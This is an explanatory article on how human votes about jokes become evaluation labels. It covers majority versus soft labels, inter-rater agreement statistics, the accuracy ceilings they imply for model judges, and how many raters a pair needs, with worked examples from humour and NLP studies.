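The dark joke about the library, "Most of the borrowers who would benefit are dead," could lose a vote to joke B and still produce more enjoyment on average. If enjoyment could be measured from 0 to 10, the 45% of people who love the dark joke might rate it 9 and the 55% who hate it might rate it 1, while everyone rates joke B 4. B would win the vote by 55 to 45, but the dark joke would average 4.6 against B's 4.

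The vote misses this because it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses the same objection to jury theorems in which each voter judges only what is best for that voter. A majority can then find the option that suits the most people, but how strongly it suits them may matter too. Averaging scores is difficult because nobody knows whether one person's 9 is the same as another's, as with Maria and Tom's scores for jokes A and B. Voting avoids that comparison by ignoring strength. Which method is better depends on the purpose. A comedian selling tickets needs people who love the jokes and can ignore those who stay at home, but the editor of an office newsletter has to think about the 55%.

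### Keeping all the votes

A researcher can avoid some of these losses by recording how the votes split instead of only which text won. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that a hard label names one answer, while a soft label gives the share of votes for each. The soft label for the library pair would be 60% for B and 40% for A. Perspectivism is the broader view that disagreement between raters is information rather than error. Researchers who hold this view may also keep each person's votes separate to learn, for example, whether older and younger raters prefer different jokes.

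*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a study of how listeners label emotions in recorded speech, notes that a hard label discards the minority's answers and the size of the win. A hard label also needs an outside rule for ties. Discarding this information can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose system X wins 60% of its pairs against system Y, each by 55 votes to 45, and loses the other 40% by 90 to 10. X has a 60% win rate on majority labels but gets only 37% of the votes. When narrow and lopsided results are spread evenly between the two systems, counting majority labels and counting votes give the same winner.

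Allowing for raters who find more than one answer reasonable can also change which model is chosen as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method picks the judge that agrees most often with a single "gold" label for each comment. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for such raters. The study covered toxicity, not humour, but a rater who likes both jokes in a pair must also pick just one.

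Soft labels can also improve training. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people who decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained on the full splits of votes matched the majority label 77.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a model trained on majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. But its uncertainty tracked human disagreement much more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49. Making every training label slightly less certain by the same amount, which requires no extra votes, left the correlation at 0.49 or lower.

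An evaluation that counts only agreement with the majority would miss most of that benefit. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that such scoring penalises honest uncertainty. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of B, a model that gives B a 60% chance describes the audience more accurately than one that is certain of B, but both get the same score.

The main cost of measuring how opinion splits is the number of raters. Kohli found that about ten per item gave most of the improvement in matching the overall split, but that learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold for other tasks. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports a similar result from simulations based on ratings of toxicity, safety and other qualities. More items are generally the better use of money for testing whether a model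 matches the majority, while measuring the range of opinion takes more raters per item, often more than ten.

A soft label from five votes is cheap but imprecise. Even if the population is evenly divided, five raters will split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 on 37.5% of pairs. In a soft label, a careless vote also looks the same as a minority taste, so researchers still need to check the raters.

### Predicting which jokes divide people

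HaHackathon was a contest that tested whether programs could predict disagreement about jokes. For it, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 7*, 2021) collected 10,000 short texts, four-fifths from Twitter and the rest from a collection of jokes. Twenty people rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. They said whether the author intended it to be humorous and, if so, how funny it was from 1 to 5. *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) later used the same ratings to compare age groups, and to compare men with women. This would have been impossible if the organisers had kept only majority labels.

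The contest asked raters a question of fact, whether the author meant to be funny, and a question of taste, how funny the text was. Raters largely agreed on the first (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.736) but much less on the second (0.124). The majority can be mistaken about an author's intention, and sometimes it probably was. One tweet, about fluffing pillows to avoid overeating, came from an account that posted almost nothing but humour. Slightly less than half of the tweet's raters called it humorous, so the official label was "not humorous". All ten leading programs labelled it humorous, and the organisers' scoring counted that as an error.

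In the disagreement test, the organisers called a joke controversial if its funniness ratings varied more than those of the median joke in the training data. They scored programs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of controversial jokes a program finds with the share of jokes it calls controversial that really are. The best of 36 teams scored 0.630. About 45% of the test jokes were controversial, so a program that called every joke controversial would have scored 0.624, and five teams' results were identical to that program's. The best F1 for detecting whether a text was meant to be humorous was 0.985.

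The labels caused part of the difficulty. The cutoff separated jokes with almost the same spread of ratings, and a spread estimated from 20 people or fewer is uncertain. Some jokes near the cutoff would have received the other label with a different group of raters, and no program could have predicted that from the text. The programs also date from 2021, so current models might do better.

### One player's choice as the truth

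In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, players complete a sentence on a black card with a rude or absurd phrase from a white one. For *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), Fettach, Bied and colleagues took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one player saw a black card and picked the funniest of ten white cards. They gave the same rounds to five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and counted how often each model picked the player's card. Each model saw every round twice, with the white cards in a different order.

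The models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, while random guessing would match 10%. Some of the shortfall was due to the models, since two other programs did better. A simple program that chose the white card with the best record in other rounds, without reading the black card, matched 19.1% of the time. A program trained on players' choices matched 19.8%.

We can't tell how far the models were from a good score, because only one player's choice was available for each round. Suppose that in a typical round 30% of players would pick the favourite card, 20% the next, 10% each of two more and 5% each of the remaining six. Two random players would then pick the same card only 16.5% of the time, so most of the models would match a player about as well as another player would. A program that always picked the favourite would match only 30% of the time. But if 70% of players would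 pick one card and the other 30% were spread evenly over the other nine, two players would match half the time, and 18% would be a very poor score.

The single choices are still useful for ranking the models, since over thousands of rounds the model that best predicts players' tastes should match their choices most often. But the choices can't show whether the models are worse than people at predicting what a stranger will find funny. Fettach and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another on 21% to 45% of rounds, far more often than they agreed with players. Two players might also agree more often than a player and a model do, though. The researchers acknowledge that they can't use their data to separate the models' failures from the subjectivity of the task. That would require a second player's choice on at least a sample of the same rounds.

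## Agreement between raters and the ceiling it sets

When several people vote on the same pair of texts, raw agreement is the chance that two of them, picked at random, chose the same text. For example, three of the five raters chose joke B about the library and two chose joke A. There are ten ways to pick two of these five people. In three of them both people chose B, and in one both chose A, so raw agreement on this pair is 40%. A 4-to-1 split gives 60%, and a unanimous vote gives 100%. A study's raw agreement is the average over its pairs of texts.

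On a two-way choice, people who flip coins agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. If two raters agree on 60% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

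The common statistics all have this form but calculate chance differently (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates chance from how often each one gave each answer. Fleiss's kappa handles more raters. It averages agreement over every possible pair of raters, as in the library example, and calculates chance from everyone's answers together, but it requires the same number of votes on every pair of texts. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With 40% observed and 50% expected, alpha is 0.2 again. Alpha can also be calculated when votes are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

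The chance term also depends on how the researcher records the votes. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of the population prefers system X's joke to system Y's. Two raters both choose X on 49% of pairs and both choose Y on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If the researcher records each vote as "left" or "right" and the positions are random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.16. If the researcher records the same votes as "X" or "Y", chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 58%, and kappa is 0. The raters still share a preference for X, but kappa now measures only whether they agree on which pairs are exceptions to X's lead, and there are none.

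Judges with similar raw agreement can have very different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared model judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Gemini probably chose the more popular of the two systems more often than GPT-5-Thinking did, which would have matched many expert votes regardless of the individual answers.

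Researchers often describe kappas in words such as "fair" or "moderate", but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) surveyed public datasets and found kappas from 0.09 to 0.94.

### When raters disagree but the label is dependable

Having the same raters vote again on the same pairs helps show whether they disagree because of firm tastes or because they are guessing. The researcher compares how often raters repeat their own choices with how often they agree with one another. If both figures are 58%, a rater's earlier vote predicts their next one no better than another rater's vote does, so there is no sign of stable personal taste.

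Raters can agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second-round scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first-round scores. Perhaps both raters' understanding of the scale had changed in the same way.

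Neither kind of consistency measures how reliable the combined label is. When 70% of the population prefers one text on every pair, two raters agree only 58% of the time, yet the majority of nine votes matches the population's favourite 90% of the time. Two separate panels of nine would give the same label on 82% of pairs, a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.16 for two individuals.

The same 58% can also come from a study whose labels are much worse. Suppose everyone prefers the same joke on 16% of pairs and the population is evenly divided on the other 84%. Two raters would agree 58% of the time, because they always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the divided ones. Two panels of nine would give the same label only 58% of the time, and larger panels would do no better, because the divided pairs have no majority. To tell the two studies apart, a researcher has to look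 at how the votes split. In the first study, more than half of the pairs would split 6 to 3 or 7 to 2. In the second, about one pair in six would be unanimous and about two in five would split 5 to 4.

Researchers who combine ratings often report only how well individual raters agree, which understates the reliability of the data they use. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured the difference by twice collecting 13 ratings of how similar two words were, for 353 pairs of words. Krippendorff's alpha between single ratings was 0.574. Between averages of 13 ratings it was 0.940. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this kind of increase:

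reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of ratings in the average. With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives a reliability of 0.946. The HaHackathon jokes had an alpha of only 0.124 for funniness, but the formula suggests about 0.74 for an average of 20 such ratings.

The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. With nine votes, the formula gives 0.63 for both of the imaginary studies above, but the true figure for majority labels is 0.64 in the first and only 0.16 in the second. Nine votes can show that a pair is close to evenly divided, but another nine might pick a different winner. A safer check on majority labels is to collect votes from a second panel on a sample of pairs and count how often the labels match, although this can't reveal a bias that both panels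 share, such as a preference for longer jokes.

### Why easy pairs raise agreement

Suppose a study has 100 pairs of jokes, and in each pair 60% of the population prefers the same joke. Two raters agree 52% of the time, for a kappa of 0.04. The researcher then adds 100 pairs in which one text is as weak as joke D, "That's a very long time!", and 98% of people prefer the other. Raters agree on 96% of the new pairs, so overall agreement rises to 74% and kappa to 0.48, even though agreement on the original pairs is still 52%.

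*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences of this kind within real datasets. In one, six people scored 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they described the change, and to 21% for how well they explained the reasons for it. Alpha was between 0.76 and 0.83 for messages whose highest and lowest scores were one point apart, but between 0.24 and 0.40 for the nearly half of messages whose scores were two or more points apart.

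Part of that drop is automatic, because sorting items by disagreement puts those with the most accidental disagreement in the lowest-agreement group. To limit this effect, He et al. also used three raters to sort the messages and the other three to measure agreement. In a comparison of jokes, a researcher could instead group the pairs before anyone votes, for example by which two systems wrote them.

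### The highest score a judge can reach

Even a judge that always knew which text most of the population prefers would miss some majority labels, because a small panel sometimes votes against the population's favourite by chance. No judge can tell from the texts when this will happen, so this judge's accuracy is the ceiling on what any judge can expect to achieve.

The ceiling for one pair follows from its preference share. Let p be the share of the population that prefers the more popular text. A single random vote goes to that text with probability p, so with one vote the ceiling is p. With three votes, all three go to the favourite with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). The ceiling is therefore:

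p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For larger panels, the researcher adds up the probabilities of every result in which the favourite gets more than half the votes. If 70% of raters prefer the favourite, the ceiling is 70% with one vote, 78% with three and 90% with nine. The ceiling for a whole evaluation is the average of the ceilings for its pairs.

Agreement between raters is usually lower than the highest agreement a judge can reach with a rater, though researchers often treat it as that ceiling. When 70% of people prefer one text, two random raters agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular text agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. Two raters agree less often because either may pick the less popular text.

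Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. They simulated two raters who labelled items partly at random. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them on new items at a kappa of 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.16. Because the two raters followed identical rules, they could equally be one person labelling everything twice, so a rater's self-consistency isn't a ceiling either. A model can still fall below human agreement if it lacks information that the raters use.

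Agreement between raters limits where the ceiling can be. If every pair is equally close and chance agreement is 50%, the preference share is (1 + √kappa)/2. Raw agreement of 58% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.16 and a preference share of 70%, which is also the ceiling for single votes. If some pairs are closer than others, the same kappa gives a lower ceiling, but never one below raw agreement, so the ceiling for single votes lies between 58% and 70%. For tasks with right answers, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly relates the observable agreement between two raters to their unobservable accuracy.

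A fair comparison between a judge and a person tests both against the same kind of label. Suppose 70% of people prefer one text in each pair. Two raters then agree 58% of the time, but a person from outside the panel matches nine-vote labels 66% of the time, because those labels contain less random error than single votes do. A judge that matches the nine-vote labels 66% of the time therefore does only as well as that person, even though its score is higher than the raters' 58% agreement with one another.

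He and colleagues therefore compared each rater with the median score of the other raters. By this standard, the best model judges from three earlier studies did worse than a human rater overall. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people on the code summaries that raters disputed most, but this advantage came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed. A human rater put in the judge's place showed the same advantage. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently improve on these results.

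### Three raters and sixty pairs of jokes

The human test in *HumorGen* shows that a small panel can establish little about a model judge. Three master's students in computer science or artificial intelligence voted on 60 pairs of jokes, and the researchers compared the majority labels with the judge's choices. They had picked the three from 12 candidates, partly because their answers agreed in a qualifying test, which should have made agreement higher than among three people chosen at random.

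The students were unanimous on 19 of the 60 pairs, or 31.7%. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous on 25% of pairs on average, and would have about a 15% chance of being unanimous on 19 or more of 60. The result is therefore consistent with the students having no shared preferences about these jokes.

If each rater picks the population's favourite with probability p, three raters are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. If the 31.7% unanimity rate is accurate and all the pairs were equally close, p is about 0.65, and the ceiling is about 72%, which is how often a perfect predictor of the favourite would match a three-vote label. The ceiling would be lower if some pairs were closer than others, and could be as low as 54% if everyone agreed on a few pairs and was evenly divided on the rest. With only 60 pairs, the true rate of unanimity could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to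 44%. At 44%, the ceiling for equally close pairs would be about 85%.

The model judge matched 35 of the 60 majority labels, or 58.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 70%. Random guessing would match at least 35 labels about 12% of the time, though the study describes the result as well above chance. The 58.3% should be compared with a ceiling of about 72% or less, not with 100%, so it doesn't show that the judge is poor.

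The judge's results on the pairs where the students were unanimous are more worrying. It matched about 9 of these 19 labels, whereas a perfect predictor would have matched about 16 if all pairs had a 65% favourite. I inferred the 9 from the judge's totals, which were 35 matched labels and 52.4% of the individual votes, or about 94 of 180. The judge matches three votes when it matches a unanimous label, two when it matches a 2-to-1 label, and one when it misses a 2-to-1 label.

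*HumorGen* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412, which it calls moderate agreement. That figure counts the model judge as a fourth rater, and it doesn't match the study's own percentages. The three students were unanimous on 31.7% of pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 54% of pairs on average. If chance agreement is 50%, that gives a kappa of about 0.09. Including the judge lowers kappa to about 0.07.

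### Cartoon experts and the crowd's ranking

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) published 284 million reader ratings of more than 2.2 million captions from 365 of these contests. Readers see one caption at a time and rate it as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). An algorithm shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% received an average of 821 ratings each, and the bottom half about 85. The average rating was 1.21, and even the ten best captions in each contest averaged 1.82, below "somewhat funny".

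These ratings rank each caption using far more people than most humour studies can recruit. But they don't directly show which of two captions would win a vote, because a divisive caption, like the dark joke about the library, can have the higher average and still lose.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, chose the funnier caption in each of two pairs for 50 cartoons. One pair contained the captions ranked 1st and 1,000th by the crowd, and the other contained those ranked 30th and 300th. A choice counted as correct if it matched the crowd's ranking.

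| Measure | Ranks 1 and 1,000 | Ranks 30 and 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy of the experts' majority | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Agreement between two experts | 77.3% | 67.7% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The experts, cartoons and question were the same in both columns, and only the distance between the captions' ranks differed. The majority's accuracy was 18 points lower on the close pairs, although with 50 pairs in each column the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 points. Accuracy therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the judge. A model that scores 66% on close pairs may be as good as one that scores 84% on widely separated ones.

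More experts would probably not have closed the gap with the crowd. If each expert had independently had a 78% chance of matching the crowd on every pair, the majority of five would have matched it 93% of the time. The actual figure was 84%. For the closer captions, the same calculation gives 71%, compared with an actual 66%. These shortfalls suggest that the experts tended to disagree with the crowd on the same pairs, especially since they agreed with one another more often than with the crowd on the closer captions. They may share tastes that most readers don't. Mistakes in the crowd's ranking would have a similar effect, because every expert who judged a wrongly ordered pair correctly would disagree with the crowd.

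The kappas look low given the high raw agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, they would be 0.55 and 0.35. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 64% and 58%. This could happen if the researchers recorded each answer as the higher-ranked or lower-ranked caption and the experts usually chose the higher-ranked one.

The same study trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from other cartoons, each labelled with the caption the crowd ranked higher. On new cartoons, the trained model matched the crowd on 84.7% of widely separated pairs and 63.0% of closer ones, compared with 71.3% and 56.2% for GPT-4o with prompting alone. On the widely separated pairs, it matched the crowd more often than two experts matched each other. Agreement between experts does not limit how well the model can match the crowd, because the model learned the crowd's preferences from the training pairs.

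Paid crowdworkers did much worse than the experts on a similar task. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to choose between a top-ten caption and one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th, the workers matched the crowd's order on only about 61% of 200 pairs. They did no better when shown ten captions from each group at once, identifying the better group less than 60% of the time. A former cartoon editor of the magazine identified it 94% of the time.

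A ceiling calculated from one group's votes may not apply to another group's labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Random error in the crowdworkers' ratings doesn't explain the difference, because both groups' combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

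## How many votes one pair needs

Published studies mostly use two or three raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers in which people judged longer machine-written texts, such as stories, summaries and dialogue. Among the papers that gave a number, three raters was the most common choice (32%), followed by two (20%). But 23% of papers gave no number, and none used a power analysis to calculate, before the study started, how many observations it needed. These figures count raters per study, so a text may have received fewer votes if the raters divided the work.

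*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. Papers stated the number of raters per item for 68.9% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 63.2% in 2022–2025. The drop is uncertain because the model's answer for this detail matched a human-checked answer on only about 69% of test tasks. Still, papers seem to omit the number for roughly a third of tasks, and readers need it to judge how far to trust a majority label.

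### Where three to five came from

The habit of using so few raters probably owes much to an early test of Mechanical Turk. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten labels per item from workers there on five language tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and also rated how positive or negative each headline was. On average, the researchers had to combine four workers' scores by averaging them to agree with a group of experts as well as one more expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and for fear even ten were too few.

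They also trained a simple program to predict these scores. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on one worker's score per headline than when trained on one expert's scores. Scattered errors do less harm in training because many examples can partly make up for them.

Neither result shows that four votes are enough to determine which of two jokes people prefer. The researchers averaged the workers' scores, which keeps information that a majority vote discards. The target was also modest, since one expert's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the other experts' scores. When Snow and colleagues used majority votes, accuracy depended on the task. The majority vote of ten workers was right 99.4% of the time about which meaning of "president" a passage used, but at most 89.7% of the time about whether one sentence followed from another.

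### The chance that the majority is right

The number of votes a pair needs depends mainly on its preference share. With p again standing for the more popular text's share, and K for an odd number of randomly chosen raters, the chance that exactly i of them choose the favourite is

C(K, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(K − i)

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to pick i raters out of K. The majority label is right whenever i is more than half of K, so its chance of being right is the sum of this expression from i = (K + 1)/2 up to i = K.

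Suppose 60% of the population prefers joke B and five people vote. All five choose B with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078. Exactly four do so with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.259, and three with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. These add up to 0.683, so the majority label is wrong almost a third of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct label for other shares and panel sizes.

| Share preferring the favourite | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 21 votes |
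|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 67.9% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

Five votes are nearly enough to identify the preferred text in a pair when 80% of raters favour it. If only 55% favour it, the majority of five votes is only about four percentage points more likely to identify it than a single vote.

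The table leaves out even numbers because, as Snow and colleagues point out, adding one vote to an odd number doesn't make a simple majority more accurate. A fourth vote can only leave the winner of the first three in place or turn a 2-to-1 result into a tie. If a coin flip breaks ties, four votes are right exactly as often as three.

To be right 95% of the time, a majority needs 7 votes when the favourite's share is 80%, 17 when it is 70%, 67 when it is 60% and 269 when it is 55%. These are the smallest odd numbers that reach 95%. For close pairs, a good approximation is

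K ≈ 0.68 / (p − 0.5)²

which gives 68 and 272 for the last two. Halving the distance from an even split therefore quadruples the number of votes. A pair with a 51% favourite would need about 6,800.

### What a tally of five votes tells the researcher

The researcher sees only the tally, not the underlying preference share. How much confidence a tally deserves depends on the preference shares of the other pairs in the evaluation. The table compares two possibilities. In the first, preference shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so lopsided pairs are as common as close ones. In the second, every pair has a 60% favourite.

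| Tally | Chance the label is right, shares spread evenly | Chance the label is right, every pair 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 66% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 89% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 98% | 88% |

A unanimous vote of five is therefore strong evidence in one evaluation and only fair evidence in the other. Jokes may be closer to the second evaluation. The three students in *HumorGen* were unanimous on 31.7% of their 60 pairs. Three raters would be unanimous on 28% of pairs if every pair were 60–40, and on half of all pairs if shares were spread evenly.

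### Where the wrong labels fall

Suppose an evaluation has 100 pairs, 25 at each of the four shares in the first table. With five votes per pair, about 24 labels will be wrong, 18 of them on pairs with a 55% or 60% favourite. With 21 votes per pair, about 13 will be wrong, all but one of them on these closer pairs.

Going from five votes to 21 on each of 25 pairs takes 400 extra votes. If 80% of raters favour the same text in every pair, those votes correct only 1.4 labels on average, because most were already right. They correct 3.4 labels if the share is 70% and 3.6 if it is 60%, but only 2.1 if it is 55%, because 21 votes are still far too few for pairs that close. Extra votes therefore help most on moderately close pairs. The closest pairs can remain unsettled even after hundreds of votes.

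How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If an editor choosing a joke to publish gets a 55–45 pair wrong, the joke pleases 45 readers in 100 instead of 55. With five votes per pair, the average loss from such mistakes is 4 readers in 100 across all the 55% pairs. It is 6 to 7 readers on the 60% and 70% pairs, where mistakes are less common but worse, and between 3 and 4 on the 80% pairs. An editor can accept losses of that size, but the same errors still distort a model judge's score.

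### Stopping early

A researcher can save votes by collecting them one at a time and stopping when the result is clear. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, propose stopping when the leading answer is ahead by at least

C√t − εt

votes, where t is the number of votes so far. C sets how cautious the rule is: a larger value requires a bigger lead, which costs more votes but causes fewer errors. The second term, with ε, lowers the required lead as votes accumulate, so that the researcher eventually gives up on pairs that are nearly even. With ε above zero, the required lead falls to nothing after (C/ε)² votes.

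With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, the required lead after three votes is 2 × 1.73 − 0.6, or 2.9, so a 3-to-0 result ends the voting but a 2-to-1 result doesn't. The next chance to stop is at six votes, when the required lead is 3.7 and a 5-to-1 result is enough. After that the researcher can stop at any lead of five, such as 7 to 2 or 8 to 3. This version of the rule always rounds the required lead up, whereas Abraham and colleagues round it up or down at random.

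The researcher also needs a limit on spending. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* includes such a limit in the problem it studies and gives ten labels per item as an example.

That 2017 framework adapts the sequential probability ratio test, in which the researcher calculates after each label how much more likely the labels so far would be if one answer were correct than if the other were. The example here allows at most 21 votes, after which the majority decides. The table shows how the rule performs and the smallest fixed panel that would be at least as accurate.

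| Share preferring the favourite | Average votes used | Label right | Fixed panel needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12.7 | 66.1% | 17 |
| 60% | 11.8 | 79.6% | 17 |
| 70% | 8.9 | 94.8% | 15 |
| 80% | 6.1 | 99.0% | 13 |

The rule uses about half as many votes as a fixed panel on clear pairs and about three-quarters as many on the closest ones. If the four kinds of pair are equally common, it averages about ten votes per pair and gets 85% of labels right. A fixed panel of eleven would get 82% right, so the overall gain is modest but useful.

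Abraham and colleagues found a larger saving on real data. They replayed 800 questions from the 2008 Mechanical Turk study, which asked whether one sentence followed from another and had ten answers each. Their rule used six answers per question on average and had about the same error rate, 11%, as the majority of all ten. Savings like this depend on having many easy items, where voting can stop early. In the researchers' own data, from a Microsoft platform for tasks such as judging search results, the gap between the two most popular answers varied almost evenly across a wide range. The rule would save fewer votes on a set of jokes with few clear winners.

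### The error from checking repeatedly

Stopping early doesn't prove that a pair has a clear winner, because a chance lead can end the voting each time the rule above checks the tally. When the population is evenly divided, the rule still stops before its limit on 63% of pairs, including the 25% of pairs where the first three votes are unanimous.

The same problem affects ordinary significance tests. Suppose a researcher declares a winner if an evenly divided population would produce a tally at least as lopsided as the one observed less than 5% of the time. If the researcher collects 20 votes and tests once, an evenly divided pair produces a false winner 4.1% of the time. If the researcher tests after each of the 20 votes and stops at the first significant result, the figure rises to 10.7%. With no limit on the number of votes, every such pair would eventually produce a false winner.

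One remedy is to demand more evidence as the number of checks grows. In their proof that the rule works, Abraham and colleagues let C rise slowly with the number of votes, which keeps the total chance of error small however long voting lasts. A researcher can also check only a few times, for example after 5, 11 and 21 votes, and set a stricter threshold for each check.

Early stopping also distorts the recorded split. With the rule above, 28% of pairs with a 60% favourite would end 3 to 0 for one text or the other, and their soft labels would show unanimity where the audience is divided. Estimating how divided people are requires a fixed number of votes on at least a random sample of the pairs.

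### Five votes on each pair of puns

Simpson and colleagues ran the largest test of panel size on jokes, using 4,030 short texts, most of them puns. They paired each text with 14 others at random, for a total of 28,210 pairs. Five Mechanical Turk workers in the United States voted on each pair, choosing which text, "if either", was funnier.

The researchers scored each text by how often workers chose it minus how often they chose its opponent, and ranked the texts by score. To see whether five votes per pair were enough, they recalculated the ranking using one to four randomly chosen votes per pair and correlated each new ranking with the five-vote ranking. They concluded that five was "more than sufficient" for a consensus ranking.

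| Votes per pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the full ranking | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Expected if every vote were a coin flip | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The correlations in the first row are high partly because the smaller sets of votes are part of the full set and so share its random noise. Even if nobody had any preferences, four-fifths of the votes would correlate at about 0.89 with the full set, as the second row shows. The real correlations are well above those in the second row, so the workers clearly did share some tastes, but 0.99 greatly overstates how closely a new study would match this one.

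The reported figures allow a rough estimate of that match if each text's score combines a stable part with random error that shrinks as votes accumulate. The correlation of 0.81 for one vote per pair then implies that a ranking from five new votes on each of the same pairs would correlate at about 0.87 with the original. The same assumption predicts correlations of 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 for two, three and four of the original votes per pair, close to the reported values. The correlation would probably be lower with new opponents for each text, because a text that met 14 weak opponents has an inflated score.

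The choice of texts also helps. The 4,030 texts included 632 proverbs and sayings that were not meant to be funny, so about 26% of random pairs would have matched a joke against a non-joke. Many of those pairs were presumably easy to judge, though a strained pun can lose to a proverb. Easy pairs make the overall ranking more stable, but they don't show that workers could reliably order two good jokes. They would also raise agreement between workers, which the researchers report as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80.

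The labels on individual pairs can be wrong even if the ranking is perfectly stable. Each text's rank is based on 70 votes, five against each of 14 opponents, but each pair's label is based on only five. If 60% of people prefer one pun to another, a majority of five voters will pick the less popular one 32% of the time. The "if either" option may leave even fewer votes that name a winner. Simpson and colleagues' conclusion is therefore reasonable for ranking thousands of texts of mixed quality, but it doesn't justify treating five-vote majorities as correct answers. For a close pair, the two texts' overall scores may predict the winner better than the five direct votes, as long as preferences aren't circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

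### When the size of the majority matters

Some uses of votes require knowing more than which text won. Kohli's experiment with 100 judgements per item shows how the number needed changes with the purpose. Kohli trained models on random samples of 3 to 100 judgements per item, with 25 training runs for each sample size. One test measured how well the models matched the split of human answers, and the other measured how well they identified the items that divide people. The task was judging how sentences relate, not humour, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

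The table shows how much of the benefit of 100 judgements each smaller number achieved, compared with training on majority labels alone.

| Judgements per item | Matching the split of answers | Identifying the items that divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

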